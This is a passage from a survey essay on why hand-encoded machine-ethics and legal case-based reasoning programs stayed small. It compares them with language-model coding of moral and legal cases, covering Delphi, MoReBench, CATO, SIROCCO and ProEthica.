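Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this was unfair, because the philosophers had written lists while the models had written essays, which have no room for every consideration. They had models write checklists for 100 of the cases and measured how much of the philosophers' content these contained:

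| Model | Philosophers' points covered by the model's checklist | Points covered by the model's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

In Truth-Teller, the encoder had to find the relevant considerations, so it is impressive that a model can now read a dilemma and list most of what philosophers thought mattered in it. But the test doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Perhaps any long list of general considerations, such as honesty, harm and the people affected, covers most of a philosopher's checklist. The gap between small and large models is much clearer in the essays, and Zhu and Lazar agree that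 writing a list and organising an argument are different abilities.

They also found that, on the 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most unique points, checklists by 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers' lists lacked. The philosophers' lists contained 2,542 that the models' lacked. A point counted as unique only if it passed both an automatic comparison of wording and a check by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 11 models, and its checklists had the highest ratio of unique points to the philosophers', 4.4 to 1. Its use as a checker doesn't explain the overall result, because every other model also had more unique points than the philosophers. Philosophers should still check how many of the extra points matter.

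MoReBench's written instructions require each point in the scoring standard to be general enough to apply to any reasonable answer. Zhu and Lazar's third finding is that 44 percent of the philosophers' points broke this requirement, and that revising them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. SIROCCO's builders had faced the same problem of inconsistent encoders, and here written instructions did not prevent it.

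Other research that Zhu and Lazar review is less favourable. In a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, emotional details with no moral relevance shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in cases with little ambiguity. This resembles Delphi's error about the drums at 12:30, though the models are far more capable. Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that models showed exaggerated forms of some human cognitive biases. Models also did far worse than people at judging what is appropriate in videos of everyday situations, where nobody has put the relevant facts into words.

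Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Perceived expertise may differ from actual expertise, because readers may rate an answer highly for being clear and thorough. Kilov and colleagues found that models matched or exceeded people under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could also shift the models' judgments. On this evidence, the best models of mid-2026 can identify moral considerations about as well as philosophers, but their final judgments depend too much on how a case is presented.

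### Where the hand work went

Learning from text solved the most obvious part of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Nobody has to score a case or transcribe it into fact primitives before a program can respond to it, and a single model can handle cases about refused treatments, baseball coaches and driverless cars. Missing terms are no longer a serious problem either, because a user can mention a new fact, such as that the patient's infection is contagious.

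Much of the remaining work is labeling. Each of Delphi's 1.7 million judgments derives from something a person wrote or marked, though the developers increased their number automatically. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with it. For some sources, they wrote a list of stock comments by hand and assigned them to examples according to the label. To score Delphi's answers, they sorted about 1,000 comments into positive and negative. Making these decisions once for thousands of cases is far more efficient than encoding each case by hand, but a single mistake could also affect thousands of cases.

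A model already trained on a large amount of text needs fewer labels than one might expect. With only 0.1 percent of the training data, at most about 1,700 judgments, the model reached 86.9 percent accuracy, compared with 93.2 percent on the full set. Even this small sample was around 25 times the number of cases in METHAD. Training on ordinary text supplied, with almost no manual work, the general knowledge that Lenat's staff had tried to enter into Cyc by hand.

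People also choose the scenarios. As Talat and colleagues note, ETHICS includes only clear-cut cases, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how a model handles dilemmas that divide people. The Andersons likewise limited their programs to cases on which ethicists agree. Everyday collections may also leave out extreme situations, because few people ask a forum whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Delphi's team found this gap only after the public typed such questions into the website. They took 78,131 of the queries, had at least three workers check each answer, and trained an improved version on the resulting 200,000 judgments. Its disagreement with the human rights statements fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent.

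The builders of MYCIN and R1 had worked in much the same loop. The website made the loop much faster because thousands of strangers looked for mistakes, whereas a program that accepts only coded cases gets few testers. But the corrections came from crowd workers, who could say an answer was wrong without having to explain why.

Written guidelines now serve some of the purposes that rules and duty scores did. Companies that train general-purpose models pay people to rate answers according to instructions, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), by Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, mentions the criticism that some training methods mix conflicting values without stating which ones they include. Publishing the documents partly answers this criticism, since anyone can read and dispute them. But a model still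 has to interpret an instruction such as "respect the user's autonomy" in each case. Readers therefore cannot calculate in advance how it will treat a patient who denies having cancer, whereas they can calculate MedEthEx's result from its four clauses.

The standard of correctness has also become less certain. MedEthEx had to match the consensus of ethicists, which was narrow but clear. Delphi had to match the judgments of crowd workers, and MoReBench uses another language model to apply philosophers' checklists. Each change allowed more cases to be tested but made it harder to tell whether a disagreement was the model's mistake. When GPT-5.4 lists a consideration that the philosophers left out, it may have found something they missed or added something irrelevant, and only a person who thinks through the case can tell which.

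Reasons are now easier to get, since a current model will explain any verdict at length, but the explanation need not describe what produced the verdict. The same would be true of the chatbot that Meier would add to METHAD. The actual reasons are also harder to trace. A reader could trace a bad answer from GenEth's driving rule to one clause and the training case behind it. When Delphi rated genocide as okay if it creates jobs, its developers could suggest a likely cause, but they had no clause to change, and their main remedy was to collect more judgments.

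## Legal factors and language models: can a machine do the encoding?

Law offers the closest comparison for the ethics programs. Before building Truth-Teller and SIROCCO with Bruce McLaren, Kevin Ashley worked on HYPO, a program that argues about trade secrets. His group at Pittsburgh also built HYPO's successor, CATO. *Case-based reasoning and law* (Rissland, Ashley and Branting, 2006) describes ethics as "a law-like normative system" to which the same techniques apply. Legal researchers have spent about 25 years trying to automate the encoding. They have measured how well a machine turns a story into features and how much trained people agree when they do it by hand, which the builders of ethics programs mostly did not do.

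### A lemonade recipe in four factors

A man named Mason, who served a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade in his restaurant and lounge, went to court over its recipe, which he regarded as a trade secret. To enter the dispute into CATO, a person reads the court's opinion and decides which *factors* apply. A factor is a feature that takes sides, a typical pattern of facts that strengthens either the plaintiff's case or the defendant's. CATO has 26 factors for trade-secret law, 13 for each side. Falakmasir and Ashley (2017), in *Utilizing Vector Space Models for Identifying Legal Factors from Text*, give the passages behind four of them:

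| Factor | Favours | Evidence in the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures | Mason | He told only his bartenders the recipe, ordered them to keep it to themselves, and had the drink mixed out of customers' sight |
| Unique product | Mason | Apparently no other bar sold it |
| Knew the information was confidential | Mason | Randle, a witness, admitted that he had thought the recipe was secret |
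| Information could be reverse-engineered | The defendant | A witness said he could copy the drink after tasting it |

CATO receives only the names of a case's factors, with no details about bartenders or tasting, and compares cases by sorting those factors. Suppose an earlier plaintiff with security measures and a unique product won her case. Mason's lawyer would cite it, and the defendant could reply that Mason's drink, unlike her product, is easy to copy. The defendant could not use the difference about Randle, because it makes Mason's case stronger than hers. If the earlier plaintiff also had a signed nondisclosure agreement, the defendant could point out that Mason had none. Mason could then use CATO's hierarchy of factors to answer that his orders to the bartenders, like an agreement, show that he tried to keep the recipe secret. Ashley's student Vincent Aleven built CATO to teach law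 students to argue this way. Rissland and colleagues report that, in a controlled experiment, it taught the basic skills as well as an accomplished human instructor.

HYPO, which Ashley completed in the late 1980s, used 13 *dimensions* instead of factors. Some of them are scales. Security measures, for example, have eight levels, from minimal measures to nondisclosure agreements with employees, and HYPO could argue about which side a given level favours. In CATO, the person who codes the case decides that in advance. Bench-Capon, in *HYPO'S Legacy*, regards this as a simplification that does no harm in teaching, but it moves part of the legal argument into the encoding, as MedEthEx's autonomy score does with part of the ethical argument.

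HYPO had 33 cases and CATO 148, all coded by hand. Bench-Capon thinks that coding hundreds of cases was far too much work for a PhD project in the 1980s, and that few people would take it on today. So the legal programs stayed small too, even though law has far more published decisions than ethics. Their 26 factors allow 2²⁶ combinations, about 67 million.

Within trade-secret law, however, the hand-coded factors worked well. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program by Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley, splits a claim into five issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether its owner tried to keep it secret. It determines which side the factors favour on each issue and combines the results to predict who won. IBP was right in 91.8 percent of 184 cases. General-purpose learning methods did nearly as well on the same factors (88 percent for a program that learns rules), so the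 factors probably account for most of IBP's accuracy. The coders also worked from opinions in which judges had explained which facts mattered, help that an ethics encoder facing a new dilemma does not have.

### SMILE and the cost of reading badly

In *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, Brüninghaus and Ashley blamed the slow spread of case-based legal programs on the work of representing cases by hand. To reduce that work, they developed SMILE, which learned from coded examples to assign CATO's factors to a short written summary of a case. IBP could then predict the outcome from those factors. They tried replacing names with roles, so that "Mason" became the plaintiff, and breaking sentences into pairs such as a subject and its verb.

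SMILE's average F score, with recall and precision weighted equally, was only 0.21. When SMILE supplied the factors, IBP's accuracy dropped to about 70 percent. IBP's reasoning method did not change, so the drop came from SMILE's errors in identifying factors.

Falakmasir and Ashley later raised the average to 0.59, using the full opinions of 172 cases that legal experts had labelled. Scores for single factors varied widely. The program scored 0.94 on detecting that a former employee had brought development materials along and 0.83 on detecting that two products were identical, but zero on deception, on the absence of security measures, and on whether the information *could* be reverse-engineered.

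Some of these zeros only reflect scarce examples, since the cases contained just five instances of reverse-engineerability. But there were 24 instances of missing security measures, and the researchers suspected that the program confused them with instances where measures were in place. Perhaps an act, such as carrying off tools, is easier to detect in a text than an absence or a possibility. The evidence for this is thin, though. The program scored 0.86 on whether the defendant knew the information was confidential, which is a state of mind, but only four test cases involved it. The words it relied on most for security measures included "hinged" and "snap", which seem to come from descriptions of particular products.

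### Language models as coders

Gray, Savelka, Oliver and Ashley tried language models on another legal question, whether a police officer had reasonable suspicion to hold a driver to look for drugs. Their list has 18 factors, including nervous behaviour, unusual travel plans and a masking agent, such as an air freshener that hides a smell. Coding 211 opinions had taken seven law students two months and cost several thousand dollars. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 nearly the same written guidelines as the students and asked it to label every sentence.

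GPT-4 gave the same label as a legal expert to 80 percent of the sentences. That sounds better than it is, because most sentences in an opinion contain no factor. Researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two coders reach:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance alone would have produced about 66 percent agreement here, so the model's kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.41. Law students working without GPT-4 reached a clearly higher kappa of 0.57 with the same expert, but even they were far from perfect agreement after several training sessions and with detailed guidelines.

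GPT-4 was better at detecting sentences that contained a factor than at identifying which factor they contained. It assigned a factor to 89 percent of the sentences that the expert had labelled, but often a different one. The researchers also compared the sets of factors found in each case, dividing the number that both coders found by the number that at least one found. GPT-4 scored 0.63 against the expert. Students scored 0.73 unaided and 0.79 when they started from GPT-4's suggestions, which they said made their work faster. They agreed with GPT-4 only somewhat more than the expert did, so they did not simply accept its suggestions.

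Applying the same instructions to every case leaves less room for the tailoring that worried MoralDM's makers. The instructions themselves can still be tailored, though, and Gray and colleagues revised their prompt over seven rounds to improve its results. *Empirical legal analysis simplified* (2024), by Gray, Savelka and colleagues, reports that this kind of automatic coding reduces the burden of coding cases and improves predictions of court decisions.

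### Can a model write the list itself?

The list of factors is also the work of experts. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could write such a list from raw opinions. They gave it 50 cases in batches of ten, explained what a factor is with an example from trade-secret law, and asked for the factors behind the courts' conclusions. A person or a model then merged and tidied the results. To judge a list, they coded cases with it, trained two standard prediction methods on the codes, and correlated the predictions with the courts' decisions (1 is perfect, 0 is chance).

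| Who wrote the list | Who coded the cases | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | An expert | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Experts | Llama 3 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A model, tidied by a person | Llama 3 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| A model, tidied by a model | Llama 3 | 0.24 | Near 0 |

The second row is the best evidence in this research that labour was the obstacle. With a good list of factors, machine coding supported predictions almost as good as those based on an expert's coding. But the test set had only about 35 cases, and the results depended heavily on the model. When GPT-4o did the coding with the experts' list, the scores were only 0.32 and 0.41.

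The lists made without a person's help were poor, with some entries too vague ("Unusual Behavior") and others oddly specific. All the lists, including the one a person had tidied, contained the officer's training and experience. Opinions mention it constantly, but legally it affects only whether a judge believes the officer and is no reason to suspect the driver. How often opinions mention something is a bad guide to its relevance, and noticing this mistake took legal knowledge.

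One model found a factor that the experts had missed, disguise or deception. It came from a case in which police found large boxes in Christmas paper on a car's back seat, and a trooper explained that smugglers wrap drugs this way to blend in. Gray and colleagues think it could count as a new factor or as a variety of the existing one for suspicious luggage. This helps with the vocabulary problem, since the model needed only a single opinion to reveal a gap, whereas GenEth needed a pair of contradictory cases. But the trooper in that opinion had already explained why the wrapping paper mattered, so the model didn't have to work it out.

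### The newest results: clean passages and messy ones

*Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) uses CATO's 26 factors. The researchers had language models write and label nearly 8,000 short passages, most built around a single factor. A person who checked 220 of the passages without seeing the labels agreed with them on 217. The researchers then ran the passages through three small models and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could detect every factor almost perfectly.

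This result is weaker than it sounds, as Zhang and Ashley acknowledge, because a program that looked only at words and word pairs also did almost perfectly. When a model writes a passage to express one factor, it usually does so in plain words. Real opinions contain several factors at once, as well as disputed facts. Zhang and Ashley leave these complications for later work.

In the smallest model, the single internal component that best detected that information *could* be reverse-engineered also best detected that someone *had* reverse-engineered it. This is relevant to Mason's lemonade because Mason's witness said only that he could copy the drink. The model's full internal state still separated the two factors, but a crude reading of the model could easily miss the difference.

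Language models' errors in comparing cases are also a reason to leave that step to a symbolic program. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) gave language models three tasks of rising difficulty on trade-secret cases expressed in CATO's factors. Google's Gemini Flash got every answer right on the easiest task, 65 percent on the next and 11 percent on the hardest, where it generated over 20 times as much reasoning text as on the easiest. Newer models may well do better. But CATO compares factors by fixed procedures that don't make such mistakes, and its weak point was always the input. *DeonticBench* (2026) reviews systems that divide the work this way, with a model translating text into a logic program and a separate solver running it. One of them improved reasoning about statutes.

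Another approach drops the coded factors. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) has a model play both sides of a formal argument about a new case. One side asserts a default outcome, and the other may challenge it only with an earlier case whose factors all appear in the new one. The model still has to recognise the factors, but it doesn't list them for a person to check.

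### Hybrid systems for ethics

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a hybrid system for moral dilemmas. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, takes a text one chunk at a time, picks out the dilemmas and writes each one as a premise with the facts and one formula for each of two competing duties. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks whether the duties conflict.

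In this format, the refusal of antibiotics on religious grounds might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | `competent`, `refuses` and `dies_if_untreated` are all true |
| Duty of beneficence | `(assert try_again)` |
| Duty to respect autonomy | `(assert (not try_again))` |

The doctor cannot both try again and not try again, so Z3 would find a conflict and the case would pass as a dilemma. The model does this in seconds, and anyone can read the result. This compares well with transcribing a case for SIROCCO.

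But the case of the man who denies he has cancer and refuses chemotherapy could produce the same three parts and the same result from Z3. The premise has to capture his misunderstanding, which reverses the right answer. Z3 has no access to the story, so it cannot check whether `competent` should be true. The prompt also tells the model to make the two duties contradict each other where possible, so passing the check partly means that the model followed its instructions.

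Z3 does not decide which duty takes priority either. A program with MedEthEx's four clauses could make that decision, but it would need an autonomy score from the language model, and that score often determines the answer.

In *Principles2Plan* (2025), a language model turns a broad principle such as beneficence into rules for a particular planning problem, the user revises them, and a symbolic planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and takes the rules into account. For a robot that delivers medicine, beneficence might become a rule that urgent doses go first. This is a sensible use of people's time because experts are better at correcting a concrete mistake than at stating rules from nothing, as McDermott found at DEC. However, the quality of the rules depends on the user noticing what is missing.

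Language models can leave out information that an old-fashioned form would have required. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, found that a model's reasoning named at most one person with a stake in the outcome in up to 31 percent of moral dilemmas, and mentioned no uncertainty before choosing an action in up to 72 percent. They then required the models to name a protagonist, list everyone affected, project the consequences two steps ahead and state what was unknown before deciding. On 100 everyday dilemmas and four models, the first rate fell below 1 percent and the second fell to between 1 and 24 percent.

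The template resembles the form that Truth-Teller's encoders filled in. The result suggests that a fixed set of questions is useful even for a capable language model, though listing people is not the same as making a good judgment about them.

### Engineering cases, with and without a verdict

The machine coding closest to SIROCCO's subject comes from Quebec. Mackenzie, Kesavan and colleagues (2025), in *Canary in the Mine*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash on 387 disciplinary decisions about engineers from 2010 to 2024. The model summarised each decision and listed the articles of the professional code that the engineer had violated. In the 77 decisions that the researchers checked by hand, the model had missed no article, and its precision was about 92 percent. The false entries came mainly from suspended proceedings and from charges that the tribunal restated when it set the penalty.

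The coding is excellent, but it records something that a tribunal had already decided and usually written down with an article number. SIROCCO's encoders also recorded which provisions the board had applied, but that was easy compared with retelling what had happened, which the Quebec study did not attempt.

Shakir, Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Pushing Ethics Assessment Forward in Engineering*, coded text that came without a verdict. First-year engineering students had read about a plan to install smart rubbish bins in San Francisco and identified an ethical issue in it, such as the privacy of passers-by or the loss of income for homeless people who collect cans. The researchers coded 550 assignments by hand. A program then labelled each new sentence by majority vote among the three most similar hand-coded sentences, which is case-based reasoning over text. It labelled 380 of 472 sentences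 correctly and 37 wrongly, with the rest in between. The program only had to recognise which issue a student had raised, not judge whether the student was right or had overlooked a more serious issue.

Written cases to try this on are no longer very scarce. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) collects 196 cases in research ethics, each with an expert's opinion and a way to resolve the case. That is almost three times as many cases as METHAD has, and a current model could code all of them against METHAD's 20 questions in an afternoon. The quality of the codes would depend on which questions the model gets wrong.

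### Where the errors fall

The legal studies used different measures, so their numbers are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is fairly clear:

| What the coder had to find | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on which a tribunal had convicted | Not reported | 92% precision, 100% recall |
| One factor in a passage written to express it | Agreed with the models' labels on 217 of 220 | Wrote and labelled the passages |
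| Grounds for suspicion in court opinions | κ = 0.57 with an expert | κ = 0.41 with an expert (GPT-4) |
| Contents of privacy policies | Three law students, κ as low as 0.49 for ambiguous categories | 81.3% where all three agreed, 57.7% where they did not |

The last row comes from *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026), which checked machine coding of privacy policies against an older collection. The gap between 81.3 and 57.7 percent is partly unavoidable, since no coder can match all three people when they disagree with one another. Still, the machine had trouble in the same places as the law students. People also have trouble with more abstract concepts. In *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023), law students near the end of their degrees classified the style of reasoning in judicial opinions. They had taken courses on the subject, yet their agreement was only 0.63 on a scale similar to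 kappa.

None of these studies separated errors on factual features from errors on evaluative ones, so they can't settle whether a machine can code a feature such as "fully autonomous", but another result suggests that it may be able to. Abrams and Choi trained a language model on police reports of 41,332 pedestrian stops that attorneys had coded, and it identified illegal stops with 88 percent accuracy. Whether an officer had reasonable grounds for a stop is about as evaluative a question as whether a patient's refusal is fully autonomous.

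The model was 95 percent accurate on the three-quarters of cases where it was most confident, which implies only about 67 percent accuracy on the rest. So a machine can learn an evaluative feature for ordinary cases if people first apply one standard to tens of thousands of examples. Ethics programs have never had nearly that many examples, and a doctor would want advice on the hard cases, where the model was less accurate.

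Legal factors also suggest an easier way to improve an ethics vocabulary. Trade secret law requires reasonable efforts to keep a secret, but CATO has no factor for that conclusion. It has factors for security measures, agreements and disclosures to outsiders, which a reader can tie to particular sentences, and the two sides argue about whether these amount to reasonable efforts. MedEthEx, by contrast, takes the conclusion, full autonomy, as input. An ethicist could instead list signs that a person or a model can look for, such as whether the patient can describe his own diagnosis, whether he has given the same answer over several weeks, and whether a relative was in the room when he gave it. Two encoders would probably agree on these more often than on whether to enter +1 or +2, and others could see how the signs were weighed.

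Someone still has to gather the facts before a person or a machine can code them. The legal coders and their machines read opinions in which a court had heard witnesses, including Randle under cross-examination, and recorded what it learned. Nobody has done this for a patient who refused a drug an hour ago. If the doctor's note says only "patient declines antibiotics", neither a person nor a machine can code his reasons from it.

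## Why the systems stayed small: competing explanations

Here are the main ethics programs, with the legal program CATO and the text-trained Delphi for comparison:

| Program | Input | Who encoded | Features | Cases | Source of the right answers | Used in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller | Roles, relationships, actions and reasons | One person, in the published test | About 80 relationships, four main types of reason | Not reported | None (ethicists graded the texts) | None reported |
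| SIROCCO | Events in a restricted language | At least six people through a web site, and probably the builders | 190 fact primitives, 70 types of actor and object | 64 in 1999 | Engineering ethics board | None reported |
| MedEthEx | Six whole numbers | The team | 3 duties | 4 | A book and the team's ethicist | Prototype only |
| GenEth (driving) | Whole numbers | An ethicist | 5 | 6 | Ethicists' consensus | None reported |
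| MoralDM | Simplified English | Researchers and a language program | Cyc's vocabulary | Up to 11 | Majority of participants in experiments | Research model |
| Moral Case Classifier | Coded phrases | Guarini | 14 motives and consequences | 59 for training | Guarini's choice of outlook | Research model |
| METHAD | Form with 20 entries | The team | 20 | 69 | Ethics committees and the team's ethicists | Pilot only |
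| CATO (law) | Names of factors | Researchers | 26 | 148 | Courts | Teaching experiment |
| Delphi | Any text | Nobody (crowd workers judged the examples) | No fixed list | 1.7 million judgments | Crowd workers | Public website |

No hand-coded ethics program had more than 69 cases to compare with or learn from, and no team reported regular use. But an explanation for why one program stayed small may not fit the others. MedEthEx covers one type of refusal with 18 possible cases, so four training cases were enough. SIROCCO covers an engineer's whole working life, and its case base included only about one in six of the opinions the board had published. METHAD covers most of what a hospital ethics committee discusses, and its builders thought it needed hundreds more cases.

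### The labour of encoding

SIROCCO is the best evidence that the systems stayed small because encoding cases took too much work. Its builders had hundreds of published opinions to draw on and a web site where others could help, yet they encoded only 64 cases.

If labour were the main limit, though, the programs whose cases take the least work to encode should have the most cases. The table shows nearly the opposite. An ethicist who has thought a driving case through can score it for GenEth in minutes, yet the published driving rule comes from six cases.

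A recent successor to SIROCCO comes close to an experiment on this question. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a program that works on opinions from the same engineering board and uses a language model to transcribe them. The model reads each opinion in three passes. It first picks out roles, circumstances and available resources, then principles, obligations, constraints and capabilities, and finally actions and events. Written definitions of these nine types limit what the model may enter under each.

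One of the opinions, Case 24-2, concerns an engineer who used AI in design work without the competence to check the results. The model extracted more than 130 items from the opinion, including 18 obligations, such as verifying AI-generated designs. The reviewer changed five definitions, approved three new classes (terms that the vocabulary lacked) and adjusted one causal chain, whereas a SIROCCO encoder would have had to write every fact.

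Rauch and Weber (2027), in *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction*, tested the program on 119 cases, nearly twice as many as SIROCCO had in 1999. Its structured methods found the precedents the board had cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random choice, and did better than comparing sections of text by similarity. Random choice is a weak baseline, since a list of 10 cases drawn at random from the other 118 would contain only about 8 percent of the cited ones. At 3 to 8 times that rate, the list would contain about 25 to 68 percent of them.

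Labour was therefore a real limit, since two researchers with a language model covered 119 cases, well over SIROCCO's 64. But 119 is only about 18 percent of the more than 650 opinions the board has now published, and SIROCCO had covered 16 percent of a smaller archive. Perhaps the test didn't need more cases, but the reviewer's time may also still be a limit, because somebody has to check each one. The language model also had an advantage it wouldn't have with a new problem, because the opinions it read already contained the board's analysis. For example, one extracted causal chain links the engineer's lack of competence to the violated obligation, and an engineer with a new problem would want the program to find that kind of link.

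### Features that change their weight

Perhaps no fixed vocabulary could have been large enough. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) describes the dispute in moral philosophy behind this idea. Generalists hold that an act is right because of its relation to some principle. Particularists, most famously Jonathan Dancy, hold that a consideration can matter in one case and be irrelevant in another, depending on the other features of the case. In one of Dancy's examples, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it stops being a reason if she stole the book from a library.

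GenEth cannot represent a reason that changes in this way, because for each feature it infers a duty either to maximize it or to minimize it. Its clauses set only minimum scores, so an action that meets a clause still meets it if its score on any duty rises.

Suppose a program has inferred from earlier cases a duty to maximize the pleasure of onlookers. A boy then humiliates a classmate in front of a crowd. His action scores 0 on pleasure if the crowd is silent and +2 if everyone laughs. If the program ranks the humiliation above some alternative when the crowd is silent, it also does so when the crowd laughs, though most people would say that the laughter makes the humiliation worse.

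An ethicist could repair this by adding a feature for pleasure in another person's suffering. A generalist would be satisfied with the repair, seeing the original feature as just too crude. A particularist would expect the new feature's weight to change in some further case, and would expect the same of the next feature added.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a related problem open texture. General words clearly apply in some cases and less clearly in others, and nobody can settle all the unclear cases in advance. Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008), in *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, retell his example of two fathers taking their sons to church. One tells his son that men and boys must take off their hats before entering. The other takes off his own hat and tells his son to watch how one behaves. Hart thought both lessons leave room for doubt, such as whether a hood counts as a hat under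 the spoken rule, or whether the demonstration is only about hats.

"Harm" is open-textured too. Lanzarone and Gobbo point out that a robot forbidden to injure people would have to work out whether psychological injury counts. MedEthEx's answer about the drug for viral symptoms depended on whether the encoder counted untreated symptoms as harm or as a lost benefit. Adding a feature doesn't help, because the encoder still has to decide where the feature applies.

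### Building principles up from cases

The main reply to particularism is that decided cases can gradually supply a principle's meaning, so it doesn't need a complete definition beforehand. McLaren built SIROCCO on this idea. *Case Repositories* (2023), which proposes case-based reasoning for aligning AI with human values, traces the idea to the common law, where principles emerge from cases and judges apply them flexibly.

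Lanzarone and Gobbo show how a program might do this, using a standard machine learning exercise. The program starts with vague rules, for example that someone who hates a person and has a weapon kills that person, and that depressed people hate themselves. It also gets one concrete case, in which John is depressed and has bought a gun. It works out why the case fits the rules (a gun is a weapon, and buying something means having it) and stores a concrete rule that a depressed person who buys a gun kills himself. If someone also enters a hierarchy that classes guns and sleeping pills as dangerous objects, and states that the extension is allowed, the stored rule covers sleeping pills too.

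The program has connected "weapon" to observable things. But its rule would also classify everyone who is depressed and has bought sleeping pills as a suicide, because the example left out nearly everything that matters. A person also had to decide that pills and guns belong together, which again raises the question of open texture.

Rules with exceptions are another way to build on cases. In Lanzarone and Gobbo's example, hurting someone is wrong unless it was self-defence, and self-defence is no excuse if it was out of proportion. A program applies the general rule unless it can prove an exception, and withdraws its conclusion if a new fact proves one. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an architecture of this type for AI systems. The architecture represents reasons in a logic in which stronger reasons can defeat weaker ones, lets people correct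 the result through feedback on cases, and does not require commitment to a single ethical theory.

If this defence is right and cases gradually fix the meaning of principles, each new case should require fewer new terms than the last, and a program's suggestions should improve as its case base grows. If Dancy is right, new cases should keep requiring new terms, and old cases should keep leading the program to poor suggestions.

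The evidence is mixed. SIROCCO's vocabulary eventually seemed to stop growing, which supports the defence. In MoralDM's tests, the share of correct answers rose with the number of cases, but the share of wrong answers did not fall. When Blass and Forbus had the program retrieve individual cases, it did worse with seven than with four. ProEthica's reviewer approved three new classes for a single opinion, although that opinion concerned AI, a new subject for the board.

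ProEthica could provide a much better test. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) describes a review step in which a person must approve each new class added to the shared vocabulary. Running all 650 opinions through the program in order of publication and counting the approvals would show whether the need for new terms eventually ends.

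Even if Dancy is right, particularism explains little about why the existing programs stayed small. It would explain this only if the builders had kept adding cases until missing features stopped them, and there is little sign that they did. When METHAD gave bad advice about Jehovah's Witnesses, the team fixed the problem by adding cases, without adding features. Trade-secret law is full of open-textured terms such as "reasonable efforts", but 26 factors were enough for good predictions of who would win.

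### How far ethicists agree

A program that uses expert consensus as its standard can expand only to cases on which experts agree. There is surprisingly little evidence on how often ethicists agree, and some of the most encouraging figures don't measure what a program needs.

*Clinical Ethics Consultation in Neurology* reports a series of 27 consultations, in 21 of which everyone involved agreed on a recommendation. Thirteen of these recommendations were to carry out or continue treatment, seven were to limit it, and one set out what to do under different prognoses. Agreement in 78 percent of such difficult cases is impressive, but the participants reached it by talking to each other, and some may have given way. A program that learns from one ethicist's answers and advises another needs the two to agree without discussion.

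Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, came closer to testing this. They gave the same Alzheimer's case to four experts, a physician and an ethicist each from the United States and Japan, and collected their views through a questionnaire and interviews. All four wanted to bring the people involved to a consensus, but they differed in their assessments and recommendations. Four experts are too few to tell how much of the difference was cultural.

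GenEth's test is more informative because all five ethicists answered the same questions. They were unanimous on only 61 percent, even though the program's builders had expected agreement on most of the questions.

Ethicists can also disagree about what the terms mean. Kusterbeck, writing for the medical publisher Relias Media, reports on research into which sources ethicists cite when they give advice. Two of the most frequently cited are statements by professional societies on potentially inappropriate treatment, and they define it differently. Two ethicists could therefore cite different statements to support opposite advice about withdrawing life support, and they would assign different values to a feature called "inappropriate treatment."

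Some apparent disagreement may only reflect missing facts. *Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* found that the consultants often withheld judgment because the professionals who had asked for advice gave them little information. The researchers suggest that these professionals either didn't realize that a fact mattered or worked in places where nobody collected it. Someone coding cases by hand would have the same difficulty, because they can't score a fact that was never collected.

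Stenseke makes the best case against blaming disagreement for the systems' small size, arguing that philosophers construct dilemmas to find where theories diverge, and that this distracts from the far more numerous situations in which the theories recommend the same action. If so, there were always plenty of agreed cases to add to a program. SIROCCO also didn't need independent ethicists to agree, because the board issued a single opinion on each case, so disagreement can't explain why it stopped at 64 cases.

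Disagreement better explains why the programs covered narrow subjects than why they had few cases. The builders of MedEthEx and METHAD left out justice because they expected too little agreement on it. Avoiding disagreement may also have made the programs less useful, because people mostly seek advice on unclear cases.

Researchers who gave up expert consensus had many more answers to draw on. In Zhong and colleagues' survey, three of the listed works take their examples from experts and nine from the general public. Those that draw on the public include the Moral Machine and some of the sources used to train Delphi.

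### Who would have paid for them

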